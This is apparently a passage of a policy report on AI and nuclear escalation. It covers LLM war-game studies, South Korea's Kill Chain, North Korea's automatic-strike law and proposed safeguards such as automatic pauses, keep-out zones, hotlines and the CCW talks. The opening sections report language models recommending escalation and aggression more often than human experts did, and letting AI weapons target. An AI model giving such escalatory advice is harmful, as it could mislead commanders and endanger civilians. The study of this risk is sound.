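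GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models behaved less like them. Only some of the differences were towards escalation. In the first round, the models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon do the targeting.

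The extra aggression was clearest in what teams did after the misfire. The table shows how likely they were to act aggressively in the second round.

| Player | After an aggressive first round | After a de-escalatory first round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Among teams that had begun cautiously, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o turned aggressive about 20 percentage points more often than the experts. Because there were only 48 human teams, the true human figure could be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent, so GPT-4 may not differ from people. Payne's paper says this study found models "significantly more aggressive" than human participants, a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

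The instructions also complicate the comparison, because Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible. The gap therefore shows how badly the models predicted human behaviour, and not necessarily what they would advise. Their simulations were unrealistic in other ways too. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

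One of the team's checks is more relevant to advice, because it suggests that a commander's sensible priorities could lead a model to recommend a more dangerous plan. The president's orders were to protect American lives first, then protect the ships, and then avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers included these orders in the briefing than when they left them out.

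### Are the games a fair test?

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work on war games, think people have misread these experiments. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that war games exist to study human judgement and that a game between models produces data about models. They are right that Payne's results are weak evidence of how a real president would behave. Their objection is weaker when the question is what a model would recommend to a president's staff, because answering that requires data about models.

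They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings. Very little has been written on how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. If this explanation is correct, newer models may also tend to escalate unless developers train against it.

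Human players also use nuclear weapons in games. In Proud Prophet, a secret American war game held in 1983 with the defence secretary taking part, limited nuclear strikes grew into an all-out exchange. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes a 2016 exercise in which two groups of senior American officials responded to the same Russian nuclear strike. One group chose a conventional response and the other fired nuclear weapons at Belarus. People given the same problem can disagree as sharply as two runs of a language model. Machines may still escalate more on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American war games in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use.

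Role-play differs from deployment in ways that could raise or lower the level of escalation measured. A model may recognise an obvious fiction and play the part of a ruthless leader, as many people would. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each of these systems separately. Fixed menus also exclude responses that a model might otherwise give. When "none of the above" was added to a sample of the benchmark's escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

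No state lets a language model decide on nuclear use, and leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" and justifies the research by pointing to decision support. According to AI Frontiers, even a model's advice may not matter, because a leader would not follow it against their own judgement. It cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think we should trust information from AI almost all the time. But leaders do not always know where their information comes from. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 began with a chatbot, and commanders acted on it because it looked like ordinary intelligence.

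### What the results mean for military advice

The experiments give good reason to distrust a single answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a certain crisis. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who already favours a threat can then present it as independent advice. A headquarters could guard against this by running every question many times and showing commanders how often each answer came up.

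Staff could also check which options a model leaves out. The models in the King's games made no concessions, and a list of options without any would leave out the kind of compromise that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis. Asking for several ways to end the fighting, including unfavourable ones, takes a few seconds.

The experiments do not measure how much such advice would change a decision. That would require a trial in which officers play a timed crisis game, some with a model's recommendations and some without.

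They also do not test autonomous weapons. The Taiwan game comes closest, because its second round opens with an AI weapon killing people by mistake, but that mistake was scripted.

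## Why is South Korea singled out among the leading AI states?

In 2019 an American journalist pointed out that South Korea was the only country without nuclear weapons on a list of seven leading AI powers. A slightly longer list would have included others. South Korea could still set off a nuclear war without nuclear weapons of its own. It plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they launch, and North Korea threatens an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

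### Where the remark comes from

*State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) is a survey for PAX, a Dutch peace group that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. It covers seven countries chosen for being among the most heavily involved in AI and its military uses. They are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Israel and South Korea. The survey warned of accidental wars and rapid escalation because nobody knew how opposing forces' autonomous weapons would react to each other.

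Kelsey Atherton, who covered the survey for Military Times, added that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries that "explicitly lacks a nuclear arsenal". Atherton also warned that machines choosing targets faster than people can oversee them could cause catastrophic escalation.

The examples of military technology below come from the survey, some through a summary by Gronlund (2019) in *State of AI*, for the Future of Life Institute.

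| State | Nuclear weapons | Military AI or autonomy in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | ATLAS, targeting software for ground vehicles |
| China | Yes | Blowfish A2, an armed drone |
| Russia | Yes | A Kalashnikov gun module that identifies targets |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Taranis, an experimental armed drone |
| France | Yes | nEUROn, an experimental combat drone |
| Israel | Yes, but undeclared | Harpy, a drone that hunts radars |
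| South Korea | No | SGR-A1, a sentry gun |

Atherton probably wrote "explicitly" because of Israel. Israeli governments neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, and Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea joined in 1975 and so made a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The seven countries form 21 pairs. In 15 of them, both countries have nuclear weapons, and the other six consist of South Korea and a nuclear-armed state. A war between any two of the seven would therefore involve at least one nuclear power.

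Most of these wars are very unlikely, however. The United States, Britain and France are allies, and Israel's main enemies are not on the list. The six dangerous pairs each consist of one of those three allies and either Russia or China. South Korea's most likely enemy, North Korea, is also not on the list, although it has nuclear weapons.

### Does the remark still hold?

South Korea's place among the leading AI countries looks more secure than it did in 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models released in 2025 by the United States, 30 by China, five by South Korea, and one each by Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

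The number of South Korean AI models in Stanford's index was due to rise to eight after the country's science ministry asked Stanford to check again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came from a government programme to build South Korean models. The 2024 edition of the index had listed none from the country. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* reports that South Korea also has the most AI patents per head, but attracts relatively little private investment in AI and loses more AI specialists than it gains.

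Third place is far behind second, and the ranking depends on what people count. Stanford HAI uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation. It cautions that the list is not a census. OpenAI alone released 19 of the notable models of 2025, almost four times South Korea's original total.

Notable models are also a poor measure of military AI. South Korea's entries are mostly general language models, such as LG's Exaone. Ukraine does not appear on Stanford's chart, yet its forces use automatic target recognition every day.

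Other countries without nuclear weapons also have a good claim to be on the list. Canada released as many notable models in 2025 as France or Britain. Japan installs more industrial robots each year than any country except China. Germany is home to Helsing, which has supplied Ukraine with AI-guided attack drones. Frank Slijper, one of the survey's authors, told Military Times that he could not think of a country PAX had missed, but added that "there's always a number eight and the number nine".

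India is a more serious omission, since it has both nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons such as the Harpy. If PAX had added India, Japan, Germany and Canada, its list would have had eleven countries, four of them without nuclear weapons. Both countries would then have nuclear weapons in only 21 of the 55 possible pairs.

This change weakens the remark more than it weakens Atherton's worry. The United States has promised to defend its allies Japan, Germany and Canada, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A war between one of them and Russia or China could therefore bring in a second nuclear power. The United States has made a similar promise to South Korea, which shares a land border with a nuclear-armed enemy.

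### The plan to strike first

South Korea's Kill Chain is a plan to destroy North Korean missiles when an attack appears imminent. It is named after the general military term for the steps in a strike. The plan is part of a three-part strategy that also includes missile defences and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", a conventional counter-attack that would target North Korea's leaders.

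Speed matters to South Korea's Kill Chain plan because a mobile launcher is vulnerable only while it is out of its shelter. When South Korea announced the plan in the early 2010s, it aimed to complete a strike within 30 minutes: one to detect the launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to carry out the attack. Many North Korean missiles then used liquid fuel, and crews often needed more than 30 minutes to prepare them. North Korea has since introduced many solid-fuel missiles, which a crew may be able to fire within ten minutes of leaving a tunnel.

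To keep up, South Korea has to shorten the 25 minutes. A ballistic missile takes about five minutes to fly 300 kilometres, so a battery that is ready to fire could complete the whole sequence in ten. The three minutes for the decision would then be 30 per cent of the total instead of 10 per cent, and planners trying to save more time would have a stronger reason to cut those minutes. South Korea has already launched its own reconnaissance satellites to find launchers sooner. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that South Korea successfully tested a hypersonic glide vehicle in 2026, and that North Korea fired an intermediate-range missile on 3 October in protest, according to the South Korean military.

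South Korea has no nuclear weapons, which adds to the pressure. A country with a secure second strike can wait when a warning is doubtful because it could still retaliate after an attack. South Korea can wait too, but it then relies on an American president to retaliate. About half of its people live in and around Seoul, close to the border, and retaliation would not save them. South Korean leaders depend more on striking first as their trust in the American promise falls.

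Even so, Kill Chain offers only limited protection. In 2024 North Korea displayed 250 new launchers for short-range missiles. If South Korea had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be about 8 per cent. North Korea doesn't have enough warheads for all 250, but South Korea may not know which launchers carry them. A pre-emptive strike could reduce the damage if a nuclear attack were certain, but it could provoke one if the warning were false.

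South Korea has so far responded to North Korean attacks with restraint, though sometimes only under American pressure. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. South Korea replied with artillery but did not bomb the North. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, later wrote that South Korea's original plans were disproportionately aggressive and that American officials spent days on the telephone arguing against them. If the plans had taken effect automatically, the officials would not have had time to argue against them.

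A South Korean leader might also want a clash. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang and dropping leaflets. South Korean prosecutors later charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering such flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon denied the charge. North Korea threatened retaliation but did not attack, which suggests that it, too, can hold back when drones enter its airspace.

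### Sentry guns and military AI

The SGR-A1, South Korea's best-known autonomous weapon, is much less important to this danger than Kill Chain. It is a fixed sentry robot with a machine gun, a grenade launcher and infrared sensors that detect people. South Korea has used it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Slijper and colleagues describe a supervised mode and an unsupervised one, in which the robot can track an intruder and fire without further human action. In the unsupervised mode it would be an autonomous weapon. However, a spokesman for its manufacturer said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically.

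A later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, shows why such a weapon might have an automatic mode that nobody uses. Its maker, DoDAAM, originally designed it to fire by itself. A company engineer told the BBC that all its customers then asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. An operator must now enter a password to unlock the gun and give a separate command to shoot.

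Neither gun can reach a North Korean missile base. A sentry gun might still kill a soldier who strayed across the line, but both governments have a lot of practice handling border incidents. On 21 September 2026 a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the zone, and South Korean investigators concluded that the North had made it. Cole reports that North Korea wrote to the UN Security Council to deny any part in the blast. A mine also explodes without a human decision at that moment, and this one led to an exchange of accusations but no fighting.

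Software that finds missile launchers is more dangerous than a gun at the border because its mistakes could lead to attacks deep inside North Korea. In December 2018, the South Korean army announced an AI research centre with 20 to 30 specialists, and the defence ministry opened a larger national one in 2024. The armed forces have a strong reason to automate because South Korea's low birth rate is reducing the number of conscripts. Total military personnel fell by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to about 450,000.

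South Korea's government told a UN meeting in 2015 that it was wary of weapons that "remove meaningful human control from the operation loop", but according to PAX it has repeatedly opposed any regulation of them. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a research centre it shared with the arms maker Hanwha. In response, KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons and ended the collaboration.

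South Korea has not announced any plan to let software order a Kill Chain strike. The greater risk is that software gives the president a false warning of an imminent North Korean attack and nobody has time to check it.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces requires that a nuclear strike "be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack puts the nuclear command system "in danger". Kim Jong Un cited Kill Chain when he announced the law, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. The law is meant to convince South Korea and the United States that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

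The law uses the word "automatically" but does not describe a machine. It gives Kim all decisive powers over nuclear weapons and sets up a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to assist him from decision to execution. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) concludes that people remain in the loop, although the arrangement resembles the Soviet Perimeter system. Kim would probably prepare an order beforehand, and officers would carry it out if he were dead or out of contact. They would only need to establish that the condition had been met and pass on the order, and nobody would be responsible for deciding whether retaliation still made sense.

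The condition is vague. It requires only that the command system be in danger, even if Kim is alive. A conventional strike on a communications centre might meet it, even if the attacker only wanted to stop a few missiles.

The law also permits nuclear use before an enemy attacks. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, notes that an attack on "important strategic objects" need only be "judged to be on the horizon". Kill Chain depends on the same kind of judgement. If South Korea sees launchers moving and prepares a pre-emptive strike, North Korea may detect those preparations and move more launchers, which would seem to confirm the South's fears. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this pattern the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Faster sensors would help both countries detect real preparations, but each would also react sooner to the other's precautions.

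### What changed in 2026

North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea published it on a government website in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the post Kim Jong Un holds. The chairman "may" delegate authority to use these forces to the state nuclear command organisation.

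Several news reports confused this article with the 2022 law. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* quotes the law's sentence about an automatic strike as an "updated provision". The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* also presents mandatory retaliation as a constitutional change, made after Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening strikes of the 2026 war. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes the same mistake in its headline but later correctly attributes the sentence to the nuclear law.

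| | Law on nuclear forces, 2022 | Article 89 of the constitution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Kim alone | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission |
| If an attack endangers the command system | A nuclear strike "shall" follow at once | No instruction |
| Delegation | Not mentioned | Kim "may" delegate authority |

North Korea's policy of automatic strikes was already three and a half years old when Khamenei died. His death may still have influenced the new article, since the country's parliament met about three weeks later, but nobody outside the leadership knows whether it did.

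Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changes. *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), from the American research institute ISW, calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. ISW links the change to Kill Chain and to North Korea's efforts to spread its weapons over more launchers, which may lose contact with headquarters in a war. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that the article only makes existing war plans public. It traces delegated authority back to the 2022 law, although 38 North's analysis that year found nothing in the law about passing on launch authority.

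The new wording that ISW points out is weak evidence of what North Korean officers would do. Kim has replaced his senior commanders unusually often, which suggests that he does not trust them much. Delegation to a single organisation would also do little to help a launcher crew in the mountains that had lost contact with every headquarters. Kim would have to give authority to the crews themselves. Analysts warned in 2022 that delegating to lower commanders in a crisis could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*.

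### From a false detection to a nuclear launch

Suppose tension has been rising for a week and North Korea has already moved nuclear warheads to some of its missile units. The crisis could then turn nuclear in six steps:

1. North Korea brings ten launchers out of their shelters for an exercise. South Korean software detects them correctly but wrongly reports that an attack is about to begin.
2. The South Korean president has a few minutes to decide and approves a Kill Chain strike.
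3. The missiles destroy most of the launchers and a communications centre that directs them.
4. Officers in Pyongyang lose contact with several units and cannot reach Kim. They conclude that the nuclear command system is in danger.
5. They carry out the plan Kim approved beforehand, and the surviving units fire nuclear missiles at South Korean air bases and ports.
6. The American president decides how to respond.

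The false detection is easy to imagine because North Korea often tests missiles. According to ISW, it fired missiles on 6, 12 and 20 August 2026, including about ten on 20 August. South Korea's defence minister thought those ten were probably nuclear-capable. A system that treated preparations for each launch as an attack would have recommended war three times that month.

The president's approval is the least likely step, because South Korean leaders know that every previous launch of this kind was a test. They also know that a mistaken strike could lead to the destruction of Seoul. Under the alliance, they would normally consult American commanders, who have about 28,500 troops in the country. A false report would be more convincing if fighting had already begun, or if several sensors that relied on the same software all indicated an attack.

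A South Korean strike could easily damage North Korea's nuclear command system. South Korea's strategy explicitly includes attacks on North Korean leaders, so officers in Pyongyang would have good reason to fear that such an attack had started. North Korea's conventional and nuclear missiles may also depend on the same communications, a problem known as entanglement.

It is much harder to predict whether the officers would fire. North Korea holds exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command centres, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). But the officers would know that carrying out the plan would probably get them and their families killed. Kim might also have stored warheads and missiles separately, which 38 North considers a likely safeguard under an automatic system. In that case, if a strike came during a quiet week, there might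 be no missile ready for a nuclear launch, which is why this sequence begins with a crisis.

A machine produces the false report in this sequence, but a South Korean president and a group of North Korean officers make the two decisions that turn it into a nuclear war. Machine speed gives the president less time to discover the error, and the officers have less discretion to refuse under the 2022 law.

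### The American guarantee

The United States has promised to defend South Korea since 1953, and it withdrew the last of its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. After North Korea passed its nuclear law, the two allies warned that any nuclear attack would meet an "overwhelming and decisive response", Davenport reports. The promise does not commit the United States to use nuclear weapons, so an American president could answer with conventional ones. The president would also have more time to choose than anyone earlier in the sequence, because North Korea could not destroy the American arsenal.

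North Korea tries to make that promise harder to keep. Han describes a strategy of threatening American cities with long-range missiles, so that the United States hesitates to intervene, and threatening South Korea with shorter-range ones. Han estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 each year.

An American nuclear response could alarm other nuclear powers. Missiles fired from silos in the American Midwest would fly over Russia on their way to North Korea, and Russian officers would have to judge from the first minutes of flight whether Russia was the target. Missiles from submarines could take another route. Russia has also had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 2024, and China has had one since 1961. A mistake by South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, could therefore involve four nuclear-armed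 states: North Korea, the United States, Russia and China.

### Should South Korea build its own bomb?

Most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 adults in late August 2026 and found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against. Support was 78 per cent among voters of the conservative People Power Party and 60 per cent among those of the governing Democratic Party (김, *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*, 2026). A survey of 24 countries and territories led by Lauren Sukin of Oxford University, published in December, put South Korean support at 69 per cent. Across the whole survey, more than seven in ten respondents still regarded using nuclear weapons as taboo (이데일리, *핵 금기 지지 73%인데 핵 보복도 용인…24개국 여론의 역설*, 2026).

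Support falls to roughly 40 per cent, according to ISW, when people are asked whether acquiring the weapons would be rational despite possible consequences such as international sanctions and a dispute with the United States. In a poll of 1,207 Americans, 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

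South Korea's government firmly opposes acquiring nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae Myung has called the idea "unrealistic and irresponsible", because the country would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would face sanctions. The defence ministry is preparing a bill that would write the country's promise not to seek nuclear weapons into law.

Donald Trump's policy towards North Korea has strengthened the side of the debate that wants nuclear weapons in South Korea. In August 2026 Trump cut short the allies' main annual exercise and spoke warmly of Kim, who he said had 57 nuclear warheads. Two leading conservative politicians, Na Kyung-won and Ahn Cheol-soo, then called for a South Korean bomb, while a third, Yoon Sang-hyun, proposed bringing back American nuclear weapons. According to ISW, South Korean public opinion could shift too if the United States stopped insisting that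 North Korea disarm, because people would fear that their ally was abandoning them.

A South Korean bomb might make Kill Chain less urgent, but only if the weapons could survive a first strike. A president who could then retaliate without American help would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. A small arsenal at a few known bases, five minutes' flight from North Korean launchers, would give both countries a reason to fire first. The most dangerous period would probably come before the weapons were ready, when North Korea could still hope to destroy them and the United States might already have withdrawn its guarantee.

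Submarines could eventually solve the problem of survival. South Korea is developing nuclear-powered ones with American approval, after Lee and Trump reached an agreement in October 2025. In the poll, 58 per cent of Americans supported the project. South Korea plans to arm the submarines only with conventional weapons, and the first is unlikely to enter service before the mid-2030s.

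## What could slow escalation down or stop it?

Most proposed safeguards either stop automated fighting from growing before people can step in, or make it safer for leaders to wait once it has grown. A government can adopt some of them alone, but others need a rival's consent. The talks involving more than a hundred countries have produced the least so far.

### Limits and pauses inside the weapon

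The simplest limits confine an autonomous weapon to a set area, a set time and a narrow class of targets. A drone confined to a square 10 kilometres on each side has a hundredth of the area to search that it would have in a square 100 kilometres on each side, so it should meet roughly a hundredth as many things its designers did not foresee. A time limit ends the weapon's search before the situation has changed much since launch. Target limits help less near nuclear forces, because software cannot distinguish a nuclear missile launcher from an identical conventional one.

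States have imposed such limits on simpler weapons for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

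On 4 September 2026 a group of experts from the treaty's member states adopted a list of "elements" for possible rules on autonomous weapons. Under these elements, states should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Armed forces object that an enemy who works out the limits can move outside them. This disadvantage is small for a short-range drone, whose battery already restricts it to a few kilometres and about half an hour, and much greater for a weapon that hunts ships across an ocean.

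With an automatic pause, the software launches at most two automatic counter-attacks before waiting for a person, though it may keep shooting down incoming missiles. In the earlier illustration, in which each side answers with 1.2 times the force it received, an exchange that began with one missile reached a total of about 225 after ten round trips. A limit of two automatic counter-attacks keeps the total between seven and ten, even if only one side adopts it, because the other side's software then has no further attacks to answer.

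A side that pauses has to absorb the last attack without replying immediately, and an enemy who has already decided on war will keep firing. In that case, the pause delays the next counter-attack by about as long as an officer needs to order it. A five-second trading halt steadied a futures market in 2010, but an officer would need minutes to find out what had been hit and by whom.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to build weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask its operator for further input. But the directive sets no limit on the number of automatic counter-attacks.

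The directive does not require a human in the loop either. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Crew-supervised defensive systems such as Phalanx are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

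These rules date from January 2023. Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update them, but the deadline passed on 3 September 2026 and the new version had still not appeared late that month, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). In July, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions but against an overhaul.

### Distance from nuclear forces

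A keep-out rule would bar autonomous weapons from operating near nuclear missile bases, warning radars and the satellites that serve them. A government can program these areas into its own weapons unilaterally. If it also agrees on the areas with a rival, the rival has less reason to fear that a nearby drone is the start of a disarming strike.

No nuclear-armed states have agreed on such a rule for autonomous weapons, but India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and similar facilities, but not missile bases or command posts, which matter more for escalation.

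Under a military agreement of September 2018, the two Koreas had to keep drones 10 to 15 kilometres from their border and aeroplanes further away. Critics in Seoul complained that South Korean drones could no longer watch North Korean artillery properly. South Korea suspended the no-fly zones in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite, North Korea then abandoned the agreement, and the South suspended the rest in 2024. A dispute over something else had made both governments unwilling to accept the agreement's drawbacks. President Lee Jae Myung promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step.

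Secrecy is a harder problem. In the example of the two navies, the country that owns the shore command post would have to reveal that the post is linked to missile submarines to get it onto a protected list. If war came anyway, the enemy could use the list to choose targets. A government could ask for large protected zones to hide its important sites among many others, but its rival would then suspect it of sheltering ordinary missiles there.

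Satellites are easier to protect in this way because everyone can already see where they are. James Acton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits, where early-warning satellites fly. A satellite's entry into a zone would serve as a warning before it could do any harm, and the other side could use its own telescopes and radars to check compliance. The rule would not stop a laser fired from the ground.

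### Arsenals that allow leaders to wait

A state can also make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, so that its leaders are under less pressure to act quickly. Small improvements can have a large effect. If more frequent moves and better camouflage cut an attacker's chance of destroying each of 20 launchers from 95 to 80 per cent, its chance of destroying them all falls from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent. Leaders must also survive and be able to send orders to the launchers, which requires spare communication lines and more than one command post.

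Every nuclear-armed state does something to protect its nuclear forces from attack, and this needs no treaty. But protection is expensive and takes years. Missiles that move around in a crisis are harder to guard and may depend more on their local commanders. Rivals may also mistake protection for preparation to attack, especially when a state builds more launchers as well as hiding those it has. Rivals are less likely to misread submarines this way, but it will probably be a long time before North Korea or Pakistan can build a submarine force that could survive against the American or Indian navy.

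The United States could in principle choose not to target its weaker rivals' launchers, since a North Korean leader who expects his launchers to survive has less reason to fire early. South Korea would find this very hard to accept, because its Kill Chain plan to strike those launchers first is its main hope of limiting the damage from a real attack. Wider adoption is difficult because of disagreement about whether an enemy is more dangerous when it fears losing its launchers or when it is confident they will survive.

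### Hotlines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their directors of military operations, who used it on 10 May 2025 to arrange a ceasefire.

A hotline can slow escalation only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls. Governments sometimes refuse calls to show anger, so hotlines are least reliable during the crises they are meant for.

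Even a prompt call would come too late to stop a three-minute exchange between drones, but it could affect what follows. A government that has just destroyed a radar could tell its rival within minutes that it is not attacking nuclear forces, and the rival's leaders might have satellite data that supports this. They would still have reason to doubt the caller, because an attacker preparing a nuclear strike would also offer reassurance. An announcement that all drones are returning to their ships is easier to believe, because the other side can watch them do it. The channel for AI-related incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 could carry such messages, if the people on duty can reach military commanders quickly.

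### An agreement on incidents between machines

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea, and some collided. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Pilots had to show "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. Naval officers reported incidents through attachés and met every year to review them.

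The two sides were able to sign the agreement partly because it limited neither side's weapons. Serious incidents became less frequent afterwards, although détente may explain some of the improvement. But in 1988 Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

A 2014 memorandum between the American and Chinese defence ministries sets rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but they are voluntary. No such agreement exists for autonomous systems, though Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed one in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security.

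A version for machines would need more numbers than the original, because a pilot can interpret "caution and prudence" but a programmer needs a distance in metres. In 1972 the Soviet side wanted fixed distances, but the American side refused because navies like to decide for themselves how close to sail. With drones, a fixed line would clearly help by giving a ship's crew time to radio a warning. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than three minutes to reach a ship from 10 kilometres away, whereas a missile at 300 metres per second takes 33 seconds. The drone's slow speed also lets the crew be fairly sure that it is not a missile.

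The table applies some possible rules to the illustration of the two navies in the disputed strait.

| Step in the clash | Possible rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A drone turns sharply in bad weather | Drones stay 10 km from warships and broadcast an identity code | The storm carries it over the line or its transmitter fails |
| The destroyer's software shoots it down | The ship reports at once that it fired in self-defence | The other side does not believe the report |
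| The swarm fires back within seconds | No automatic attacks on ships with crews | One navy secretly keeps the old setting |
| Sister ships attack the shore command post | No attacks on land without an order from the capital | The capital gives the order |
| Leaders lose contact with their submarines | The capitals speak at once, and the attacker states what it hit | The statement sounds like a trick |

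The ban on automatic attacks against crewed ships would do the most good. It would limit the losses to one drone, which governments have usually tolerated, whereas the clash would otherwise kill sailors before anybody could make a telephone call.

A similar agreement would be harder to apply in a disputed strait. The 1972 agreement applied to the high seas, and each navy might claim that part of the strait is its own territorial waters, where the rules do not apply. A useful agreement would have to apply wherever the forces meet and state that it does not settle who owns the waters. Some governments would still refuse, because following common rules with an intruder can look like accepting its presence.

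### The Geneva conference of November 2026

After more than ten years of discussion, the 128 member states of the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their latest expert group had worked since 2023 under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

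The CCW decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In October, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed that states negotiate for 15 days a year and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft within a year. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

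*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. The table combines that account with Schialer's original proposal.

| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
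| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The states adopted the last version. The group will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and for ten more in 2028. It must then report to the 2028 meeting of member states and recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so the same governments can block it again.

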